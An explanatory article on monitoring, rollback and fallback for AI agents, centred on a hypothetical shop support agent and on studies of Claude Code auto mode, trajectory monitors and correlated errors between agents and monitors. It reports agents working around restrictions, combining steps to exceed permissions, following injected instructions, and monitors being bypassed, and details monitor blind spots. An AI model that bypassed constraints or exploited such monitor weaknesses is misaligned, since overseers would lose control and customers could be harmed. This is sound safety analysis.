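Unlimited retries are also a security problem. Wu, Li and colleagues give the example of a software release that has to pass a random sample of tests. The first sample finds a defect, but the agent crashes before recording it. After the restore, a new sample misses the defect and the release goes ahead. Anyone who can trigger restores can keep drawing samples until one passes, so failed checks should be recorded in a log that restores don't change.

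### Returning to an earlier point

Restarting an agent from the beginning discards good work along with bad. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent choose an earlier checkpoint to return to when it judges that it is stuck. The software restores both the prompt and the project files to that checkpoint and adds the agent's short summary of what went wrong.

One team used 82 long engineering tasks to test rewinding an agent to a chosen checkpoint. In each task, a checker reports the first requirement the agent hasn't met. Agents that carried on without a reset completed 62.2 percent of the tasks with GPT-5.4 and 33.7 percent with GPT-5.4 mini. Starting over with notes from earlier attempts raised both rates, and rewinding raised them the most. The same team designed the benchmark and the method. Few customer support agents have a checker that reliably reports what is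 still wrong.

Restoring the files no longer takes long. *DeltaBox* (Dong, 2026) reports rolling back a sandbox's files and running processes in an average of 1.86 milliseconds by storing only what changed between checkpoints.

Work on effects outside the sandbox is much thinner. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, built one of the more complete systems, which covers files, running processes and a remote database. When an agent changes the database, Planarian handles the request like this:

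1. It checks whether it can make the change reversible. If it can't, it refuses the request.
2. It saves the old contents of the affected rows, makes the change and notes which rows are new, all in a single database transaction.
3. On a rollback, it works through its log from the latest change to the earliest, restoring old rows and deleting new ones.

The sequence in which changes are undone matters because later changes can depend on earlier ones. If the agent added a customer and then an order for that customer, the order has to be removed before the customer.

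In replays of recorded runs, Planarian increased running time by about 1 percent on nine system-administration tasks and 3 percent on 50 database tasks. An agent that could return to earlier points in a game scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't in a Mario game, but 1.4 times as high in two other games. Taking snapshots without using them also raised the scores somewhat, so some of the gain probably comes from changes in the game's timing.

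Planarian has two limits that matter for the shop: its reversible operations so far cover only databases, and its design assumes that nobody else changes the same data. But customers edit their own records. If the agent changes customer A's address, A corrects it, and the shop then rolls back the agent's change, the old address overwrites the correction.

Planarian keeps the existing prompt and adds a note about the rollback, so any planted instruction remains. AgentRewind removes everything after the checkpoint, but it adds a summary from an agent that may have been following that instruction. After a suspected attack, the shop should restore the earlier prompt and leave the summary out. The summary could also contain customer data, which is another reason to leave R at "yes".

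### Compensating for what can't be reversed

Most outside services have no undo function, so the agent's software has to take a new action that counteracts the old one. Database researchers call this compensation. A saga is a long transaction in which each step has a compensating step. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this approach to language-model agents, using saved inputs and outputs to reverse a single operation or a whole workflow. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called STRATUS, in which an undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions and reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse.

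Compensation is usually the last resort. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), the software first retries an operation if the error looks temporary, and then has the model look for an alternative. If both fail, it compensates for the completed actions and gives the model a report to use in making a new plan. For the support agent, this sequence should apply only to technical failures, because telling the model to look for an alternative after the gate denies an action would encourage it to find a way around the policy.

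For the support agent, compensation might look like this:

| Action | Compensation | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to the wrong customer | Ask the payment service to reverse it | The customer may have spent the money |
| E-mail with a false promise | Send a correction | The customer may have acted on the promise |
| E-mail with another customer's record | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient has the data |
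| New credential | Revoke it | Anything done with it so far |

Tallam proposes sorting actions into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable when writing the policy, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. Under this scheme, permission for an action includes permission for its compensation. The compensation should still pass through the gate, because reversing a refund, for example, takes money from a customer and can go wrong.

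A crash between an action and its log entry can make it impossible for the software to determine whether there is anything to compensate. Wu, Li and colleagues interrupted 96 workflows at that point, covering payments, messages and changes to resources. Recovery went wrong in 90 of them when the software acted before recording, mostly because it could repeat the action, and in 93 when it recorded before acting, because it could skip an action that had never happened. Changing the order doesn't help, so the outside service has to cooperate, for example by accepting a unique key with each payment and reporting later whether it has processed that key.

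### A trusted fallback

In aviation and control engineering, switching to a backup controller is often better than stopping the system or undoing its actions. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches control from a complex controller to a simple, verified one when safety is at risk. *GURU* (2026) traces this form of run-time assurance to work by Sha in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

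The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the backup manoeuvre uses up 300 metres of height, the aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, and the monitor checks every half second. The aircraft loses 50 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch at any reading below 350 metres. If it waited at 340 metres, the aircraft would be at 290 by the next check, too low for the manoeuvre. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the general point that a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers know the region from which the backup can recover.

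Most language-model agents lack both parts. No simple, verified program can take over an arbitrary conversation about a missing parcel, and no equations predict how a customer will react. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question whether such methods can transfer to language-driven controllers. The exceptions are agents with a narrow technical job, such as GURU's language-model agents. They work on engineering tasks for which validated solvers and collision-avoidance algorithms already exist, and a rules engine decides when those take over.

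One weaker fallback for the support agent is a read-only mode, in which it can look up a parcel but can't issue refunds or send e-mail. The shop has to disable the page fetcher too, since a request for a page can carry customer data out. Read-only mode keeps the agent from leaking records, but it is safe only where doing nothing is safe. If the shop has promised a refund by 17:00, for example, the agent can't pay it.

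A person has to take over for that, and the timing works as it does in the aircraft example. If the staff's queue is two hours long and a refund takes half an hour to check, the monitor has to hand the case over by 14:30. The employee needs a list of what the agent has done and what is still open. This list should come from the monitor's log and the payment ledger, because the problem that made the case need a person may also have made the agent's own summary wrong.

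## Using a language model as the monitor

A formula over tool calls can enforce the refund limit and the e-mail policy, but it can't decide whether a customer asked for a refund. Compare two conversations with the support agent:

| Customer's message | Agent's tool calls | Correct verdict on the refund |
|---|---|---|
| "The kettle arrived cracked. Please refund me." | Read record, issue refund of 40 dollars | Allow |
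| "The kettle arrived cracked. What would I get back for it?" | Read record, issue refund of 40 dollars | Deny |

A monitor that receives only the tool calls must return the same verdict for both rows. If it also receives the messages, the two histories differ, but a program must then interpret each message. A keyword search isn't enough, because customers can ask for their money back in many ways and can mention refunds without wanting one.

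The e-mail policy avoids the problem because a person records each approval through a separate channel, so the monitor can check for an event instead of interpreting meaning. This works less well when approvals are frequent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93 percent of permission prompts.

An agent's built-in controls also can't enforce many of the rules developers write. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) studied the instruction files for Claude Code in 481 public projects. Of the 870 security rules in them, only about 4 to 16 percent matched a built-in control, depending on how strict the comparison was. A built-in control can enforce "Never run npm publish" by blocking that exact command, but it can't enforce "Never put customer secrets in logs", which requires deciding what counts as a secret.

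The remaining rules don't all need a language model. The support agent's e-mail policy would probably count as unmatched, but two bits of memory can enforce it. Yan sorted the unmatched rules by whether extra code could check them, but no person verified the sorting, so we don't know what share needs judgement.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode replaces most of the user's approvals in Claude Code with a language model's verdicts. It sorts actions into three tiers:

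1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run at once. So do actions that the user's own settings allow, except that auto mode suspends settings broad enough to let any program run.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests, new sub-agents and file operations outside the project.

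The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. Its instructions contain more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as sending internal data outside or disabling logs. They also tell it to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job may belong to someone else.

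The check has two stages. In the first, the model answers with a single token, yes or no, under instructions to err towards blocking. If the answer is to allow, the action runs. Otherwise the second stage gives the model the same input and has it reason in writing before it decides. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | False alarms in 10,000 real tool calls | Misses in 52 real dangerous actions | Misses in 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
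|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Of 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage would stop 850 and the second would release 810 of those. But the second stage receives only the actions that the first stops, so it can't catch harmful actions that the first allowed, and it can mistakenly release harmful ones that the first stopped.

The 52 real cases came from Anthropic staff sessions in which someone had refused the action or flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The measured miss rate was 17 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

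In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated in interpreting what the user meant, which is the task that required a language model in the first place.

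### What the classifier receives

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but withholds the agent's prose and the tool results. The prose could contain a persuasive but false argument, such as that the user had already approved the action. Planted instructions usually arrive in tool results, and the classifier can't follow instructions it never receives.

Suppose the support agent ran under such a classifier and read a web page containing an instruction to email customer records to a claims address. The classifier would receive a customer's question about a parcel, followed by the agent's request to email a record to an address nobody had mentioned. It could block the email without seeing the page.

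However, the classifier can't trace where a value came from. If the agent is about to delete "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the agent may have looked up the ID or invented it. A formula can help here, because a rule like Kekatos and colleagues' payee check traces values through tool results without interpreting prose.

When Anthropic added the prose and the tool results to the input, the classifier did worse on the real dangerous actions. With only tool calls as input, and no user messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

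Sub-agents need an extra check because the main agent's task appears where a user's message normally would, which would make every task look authorised. The classifier evaluates the task when the main agent hands it over, and reviews the sub-agent's actions when the work comes back. If this review finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the result.

When the classifier denies a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed. After 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. The limit of 20 applies even when harmless calls occur between the denials. Ordinary counters track the denials, so this part of the monitor's memory doesn't depend on a model.

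### How well auto mode works

Anthropic announced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and it became generally available on 10 July. Anthropic made it the default on several plans from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and an October update announced the same change for most other Claude apps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while runs without a user still started in manual mode.

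To justify the change, Anthropic compared auto mode with people. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (The command never ran.) The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The published figures imply this breakdown:

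| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

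The study is good evidence that people who click through prompts make poor monitors, but weaker evidence about careful reviewers. The testers had no projects of their own at risk. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the study didn't test ambiguous consent, which was behind most of the misses in March. Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate for these sessions. It also commissioned the study and sells the product that was tested.

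Its other evidence has similar limits. Anthropic looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade them for harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode for Anthropic by attacking it with synthetic dangerous actions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the project, such as whether a repository is public. The miss rate across all the attacks, including a set Anthropic never had access to, fell from 12 to 7 percent.

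A third company, Trajectory Labs, tested planted instructions, also on commission. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already 0.09 percent without auto mode, so the test mainly measured the models' own resistance and provides very little evidence about the monitor. The comparison is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same evaluation. Attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode.

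An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much worse results. It used 128 tasks written so that the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope wasn't. Across the 253 actions evaluated in April that changed something, auto mode missed 81 percent of the dangerous ones. Part of the reason was the second tier, which let the agent edit files inside the project without sending the edits to the classifier. This accounted for 93 of the actions, although such an edit can have the same effect as a command. Even among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones.

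Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17 percent. They also tested the preview, months before the August changes. But miss rates for the same product range from 5.7 to 81 percent, so a shop can't assume that any of them applies to its own support agent.

The August results also need outside confirmation. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, has asked for it. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher got past auto mode in small-sample tests, and that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative".

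### Reviewing the whole run

A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss a problem that spans several actions. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle never arrived, and the support agent refunds it. Ten minutes later, the customer asks how to descale the same kettle, and the agent asks to e-mail them instructions. Each action looks fine on its own, but together they show that the agent refunded a kettle that had arrived.

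OpenAI found a more serious case of this kind while its staff were using a model built for very long tasks. The model had taken steps that were acceptable individually but added up to something that wasn't permitted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused access to the model in response and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

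OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It gives no detection or false-alarm rate, and the model may not have repeated its earlier behaviour in every replay. The new safeguards also included changes to the model's training, so improvements in later use can't all be due to the monitor.

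The method can detect a problem too late. In the kettle example, the refund has already gone out by the time the second e-mail reveals the problem. A pause can prevent the next step, but the shop still needs a gate on each refund.

Reviewing everything also takes a lot of computation. Imagine a run of 200 steps that each add 500 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole run after every step processes about 10 million tokens in total, compared with 550,000 if it does so after every 20 steps. In the cheaper version, however, up to 20 actions can take effect before the monitor reads them. (Reusing stored computation reduces the cost but not the delay.)

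OpenAI's review of its own coding agents, described in March 2026, has a longer delay. The model used at that time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, examined 99.9 percent of the company's internal coding traffic after the fact, and OpenAI passed the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. The review found agents that worked around restrictions to finish a task, but no sabotage or scheming. It also flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, though this is a weak test because employees can report only what they notice.

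This review suits behaviour that OpenAI can correct later by changing the model or its permissions, but it can't stop an e-mail from being sent.

Unlike Claude Code's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer received the agent's reasoning. Reasoning can reveal a plan before any single action looks harmful, while a classifier that reads only actions can still catch an agent that hides its plan. Anthropic calls the two approaches complementary. A team could use both, as long as the monitor never treats the agent's reasoning as permission to act. With either approach, the monitor may share blind spots with an agent built on a similar model.

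### Combining uncertain facts

A language model's answer can also be one input to a formula. For example, a detector might estimate a probability of 0.45 that a message contains customer data. The simplest rule treats any message below a threshold of 0.5 as clean. If the agent then combines this message with a second one whose probability is 0.25, both count as clean, yet the probability that at least one contains customer data could be as high as 0.70.

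Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep the probabilities and compute the highest risk consistent with them. Two inequalities do most of the work:

$$P(A \land B) \le \min(P(A), P(B)), \qquad P(A \lor B) \le \min(1, P(A) + P(B)).$$

In one example, an agent tries to remove the sensitive data from file A, appends file B and sends the result to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, the removal fails with probability 0.1, and file B is sensitive with probability 0.2.

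1. Data from file A leaks only if the file is sensitive and the removal fails. The probability of both is at most 0.1, the smaller of the two numbers.
2. The combined file is sensitive if data from A got through or B is sensitive. The probability of that is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

If the three facts were independent, the risk would be $0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09 \times 0.2 = 0.272$. A monitor that blocks at 30 percent or more would stop the file under the first calculation but send it under this one.

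Repeated runs often don't fail independently, because a tool tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose a removal tool fails on 10 percent of files and the agent runs it twice. If the runs were independent, both would fail on 1 percent of files. But the second run will probably overlook the same name as the first, so the real rate may still be 10 percent.

For longer runs, finding the exact worst case requires searching every combination of facts, and 40 facts have about a trillion combinations. The team therefore uses an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs. They prove that it never underestimates the worst case, though it can cause unnecessary blocks.

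They tested it on recorded agent runs with randomly generated probabilities. On 197 runs of terminal commands, with a risk limit of 20 percent, it blocked every run whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit and no others. Separate thresholds for each fact caught 72 percent of the runs over the limit. A method that assumed independence caught 60 percent, but 96 percent when given the upper end of each probability range, so most of its misses came from the probabilities it used rather than the independence assumption. The new method averaged 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per run on the two sets of agent runs.

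These scores measure agreement with the exact calculation. They don't show how many real leaks the monitor would stop, since the probabilities were artificial and the team excluded the most complex runs. The guarantee also assumes that an attacker can't affect how often the detector fails, which is hard to ensure if strangers write the text the detector reads.

The worst-case bound also grows with the length of a run. If each of the support agent's e-mails has a 2 percent chance of containing undetected customer data, the bound for the whole run reaches 30 percent at the fifteenth e-mail and 100 percent at the fiftieth. The monitor would block every e-mail from the fifteenth on. The shop would need a more accurate detector, reliable information on how the detector's errors are related, or a person to take over.

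### Predicting a violation

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely an agent is to commit a violation. It describes each situation by a few true-or-false facts and uses recorded runs to count how often the agent moves from one situation to another. It uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next situation depends only on the current one. During a run, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from then on, and intervenes if it is below a threshold.

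For the support agent, suppose that once it has read a record without an approval, the next step has three possible outcomes. It tries a forbidden e-mail with probability 0.05, finishes the task safely with probability 0.15, and otherwise stays in the same situation. The probability $x$ of an eventual attempt satisfies

$$x = 0.05 + 0.80x,$$

so $x = 0.25$, and the agent stays safe with probability 0.75. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would intervene now, while one with a threshold of 0.7 would wait.

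ProbGuard can intervene by stopping the agent or by adding a warning to its prompt. The team tried both on a simulated household robot that GPT-4o-mini controlled:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping runs at a threshold of 0.9 removes most unsafe runs, but mainly because it stops most runs. The warning is more useful, although it is only advice to the agent and can't prevent a violation.

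The team also applied ProbGuard to driving software that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs and warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, but in three of the seven scenarios it warned less than a second ahead. The longest reported warning time, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, at which ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe run.

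Each Markov chain was built from only 30 recorded runs. According to the team's analysis, a formal guarantee on the predictions would need at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for the robot, and sometimes far more. The predictions also depend on the chosen facts. If those facts leave out whether a person has approved the recipient, the chain gives the same risk before and after an approval. The e-mail monitor's two bits would be a good starting point because they already record the relevant history.

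### Formulas, models and people

For the support agent, the work could divide like this:

| Question about a pending action | Decided by |
|---|---|
| Has this customer received 500 dollars today? | Formula |
| Has a person approved this recipient since the last read? | Formula |
| Did the account number come from a lookup or from a stranger's e-mail? | Formula |
| Did the customer ask for a refund? | Language model |
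| Does this reply reveal something about another customer? | Language model, with a formula that tracks which records the agent has read |
| Does the shop owe 400 dollars for a parcel that the courier says it delivered? | Person |

Formulas are best for checking counts, order and the flow of data, because they take little compute and people can verify them. They should run first, and a model's approval should never override their denial. Claude Code likewise applies most of its permission rules before its classifier. It also has "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside, which the classifier is designed never to approve, even at the user's request.

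This order limits the damage when the model is wrong. If a customer writes a message that gets the model to approve refunds they aren't owed, the formula still enforces the daily limit, so that customer can get at most 500 dollars before midnight.

The model should receive only the actions that pass the formulas but still raise a question of meaning. For a refund, it could receive the customer's messages and the pending call, as in auto mode. If the model can't find a clear request, the gate can have the agent ask the customer instead of sending the case to a manager.

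That leaves people with the few decisions that have serious consequences and depend on facts outside the trace. Anthropic found that users rejected 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans Claude Code submitted for approval. Some of the plans were surely rejected as a matter of taste, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to its individual steps. A manager who reviews five disputed refunds a day, each with the order history and the courier's report, is more likely to catch a wrong one than a manager who has to approve every e-mail.

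## When the monitor fails where the agent fails

A monitor makes a difference only in runs where the agent does something wrong. It may perform much worse in those runs than on average, because whatever misled the agent can also mislead the monitor, giving the two a shared blind spot.

### Five things a monitor can share

A monitor and its agent can share a model or its training data, the context they read, the specification, the source of their observations, and the machine they run on. Here is one failure of the support agent for each:

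| What they share | What the agent does wrong | Why the monitor allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Model or training data | A customer asks, "Could I get my money back on this?" before deciding whether to return a kettle, and the agent issues the refund | The monitor is a model from the same family and also takes the question for a request |
| Context | A summary of a long chat says that a parcel is lost but omits the customer's later message that it turned up, and the agent refunds it | The monitor reads the same summary |
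| Specification | The policy allows 500 dollars "per customer" per day. One person has two accounts, and the agent pays 450 dollars to each | The monitor's author also took "customer" to mean "account" |
| Source of observations | The courier's tracking service lists a delivered parcel as lost, and the agent refunds it | The monitor checks the claim with the same tracking service |
| Machine | The computer's clock jumps ahead by a day, and the agent pays a customer who has already reached the limit | The monitor uses the same clock and starts a new daily total |

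A monitor that is a formula has no trained model, so it can't misread the customer's question the way the agent does. It can still share the other four sources of failure with the agent. The refund limit, for example, is a formula, and it fails if a customer uses two accounts or the clock is wrong. A formula that allows refunds only for parcels marked "lost" gives the wrong result whenever the tracking service is wrong. If the software fills in that mark from the agent's summary, the formula also shares the agent's context.

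Formal proof doesn't change this. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a verifier that passed all 42 of its unit tests but failed in use, because the language model it was checking gave it the wrong subproblems. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had one model turn the criteria of clinical trials into formal conditions. A second model then wrote programs, and a proof checker compared them with those conditions. Some programs passed by simply calling the first model's condition. The proofs were valid, but they didn't show that two models had read the criteria the same way. (This was uncommon. Excluding such programs lowered the agreement rate in one configuration from 14.3 to 13.2 percent.)

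Bad observations are especially hard to catch when they look plausible, as a wrong tracking status of "lost" would. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged explicit errors in 91 percent of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59 percent.

### What a shared misreading costs

Suppose the support agent makes a harmful error in 1 percent of runs, and the monitor misses 10 percent of ordinary errors. If all errors were ordinary, harm would occur in 0.1 percent of runs.

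Now suppose half of the errors come from a misreading that the monitor shares, and it misses 60 percent of those. Its overall miss rate is

$$0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.35,$$

so harm occurs in 0.35 percent of runs. Over 100,000 runs, the agent makes 1,000 errors. The monitor misses 50 of the 500 ordinary ones and 300 of the 500 that come from the misreading, so 350 harmful actions get through instead of 100.

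These numbers are invented, but they show why reducing misses on shared errors helps more. Halving the miss rate on shared errors, from 60 to 30 percent, lowers the overall rate from 35 to 20 percent, while halving it on ordinary errors, from 10 to 5 percent, lowers the overall rate only to 32.5 percent.

The shop might instead add a second monitor with the same 35 percent miss rate. If the two failed independently, about 12 percent of errors would get past both. If they missed exactly the same errors, the combined miss rate would stay at 35 percent.

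### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same specification, and the system runs all of them and takes the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two or more fail on about three inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple missile-defence system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the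 experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while their individual failure rates imply only about 126 such inputs if failures are independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

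The shared faults weren't confined to one university. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others. If so, a monitor that shares none of the five things with its agent can still fail on the same input, for example when a customer's message is so unclear that most readers would misread it.

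Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result for years. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students objected that the programs were casual classroom work with too little testing, and that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a later UCLA study in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that the UCLA study counted faults in the code but never tested whether the programs failed together. Quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also cite a NASA study with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, which also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. One of their critics was on the NASA team. This is one side's account of the dispute, but the NASA result is strong support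 for it because it came from other programs and a more controlled development process.

A different process might produce fewer shared failures, as the critics said, but nobody had shown that the failures would be independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

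Knight and Leveson claimed only that extra versions may help less than independence predicts, not that they are useless. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results support both points. They gave the same specification to AI coding agents in 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Forty-eight programs passed the initial 200 tests. When these were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected under independence. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

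Majority voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. If the failures had been independent, the average for a group of three would have been below one.

### The same mistakes in different models

Much of the evidence on language models comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

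Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same architecture. Mistakes were also more similar between accurate models, even when the models came from different companies.

Any monitor that works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's will approve a wrong answer that matches its own. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges in this way, each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't a miss rate.

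Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will often be right together even if they have nothing in common. The basic correction is

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. For two independent models with 90 percent accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. If the observed share is 0.91, then $k = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. The team's own measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account.

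Nine models then judged the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to itself, even after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored only 41 percent on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51 percent. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues point out that these correlations don't establish what causes the bias.

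The models in both studies are now old. Goel and colleagues' judges date from 2024, as do the newest models in Kim and colleagues' test of résumé screening. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which response was better in each of 400 pairs. The three averaged 92 percent accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

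To show what this does to a panel, Hossain and colleagues use a formula for the effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation of their errors. With a correlation of zero, three judges count as three, and with a correlation of one, they count as one. At 0.56 they count as about 1.4. The figure describes how much independent evidence the panel's votes contain, and it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

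Larger panels lose even more to shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

None of these studies had models monitor an agent's tool calls. They show that different models' errors in judgement overlap heavily, including those of recent models, but a team can't estimate its own monitor's miss rate from these results.

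### Models that judge their own actions

Using the agent's own model as the monitor carries a further risk. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (*Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026) found that models rate an action more favourably when the conversation implies that they took it. In the coding test, a model rated the correctness of a proposed fix to a program in one of three arrangements. The measure is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen correct fix above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

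| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| The fix appears in a new conversation, in the user's message | 0.99 |
| The model wrote the fix in an earlier reply | 0.92 |
| The model writes the fix and rates it in the same reply | 0.89 |

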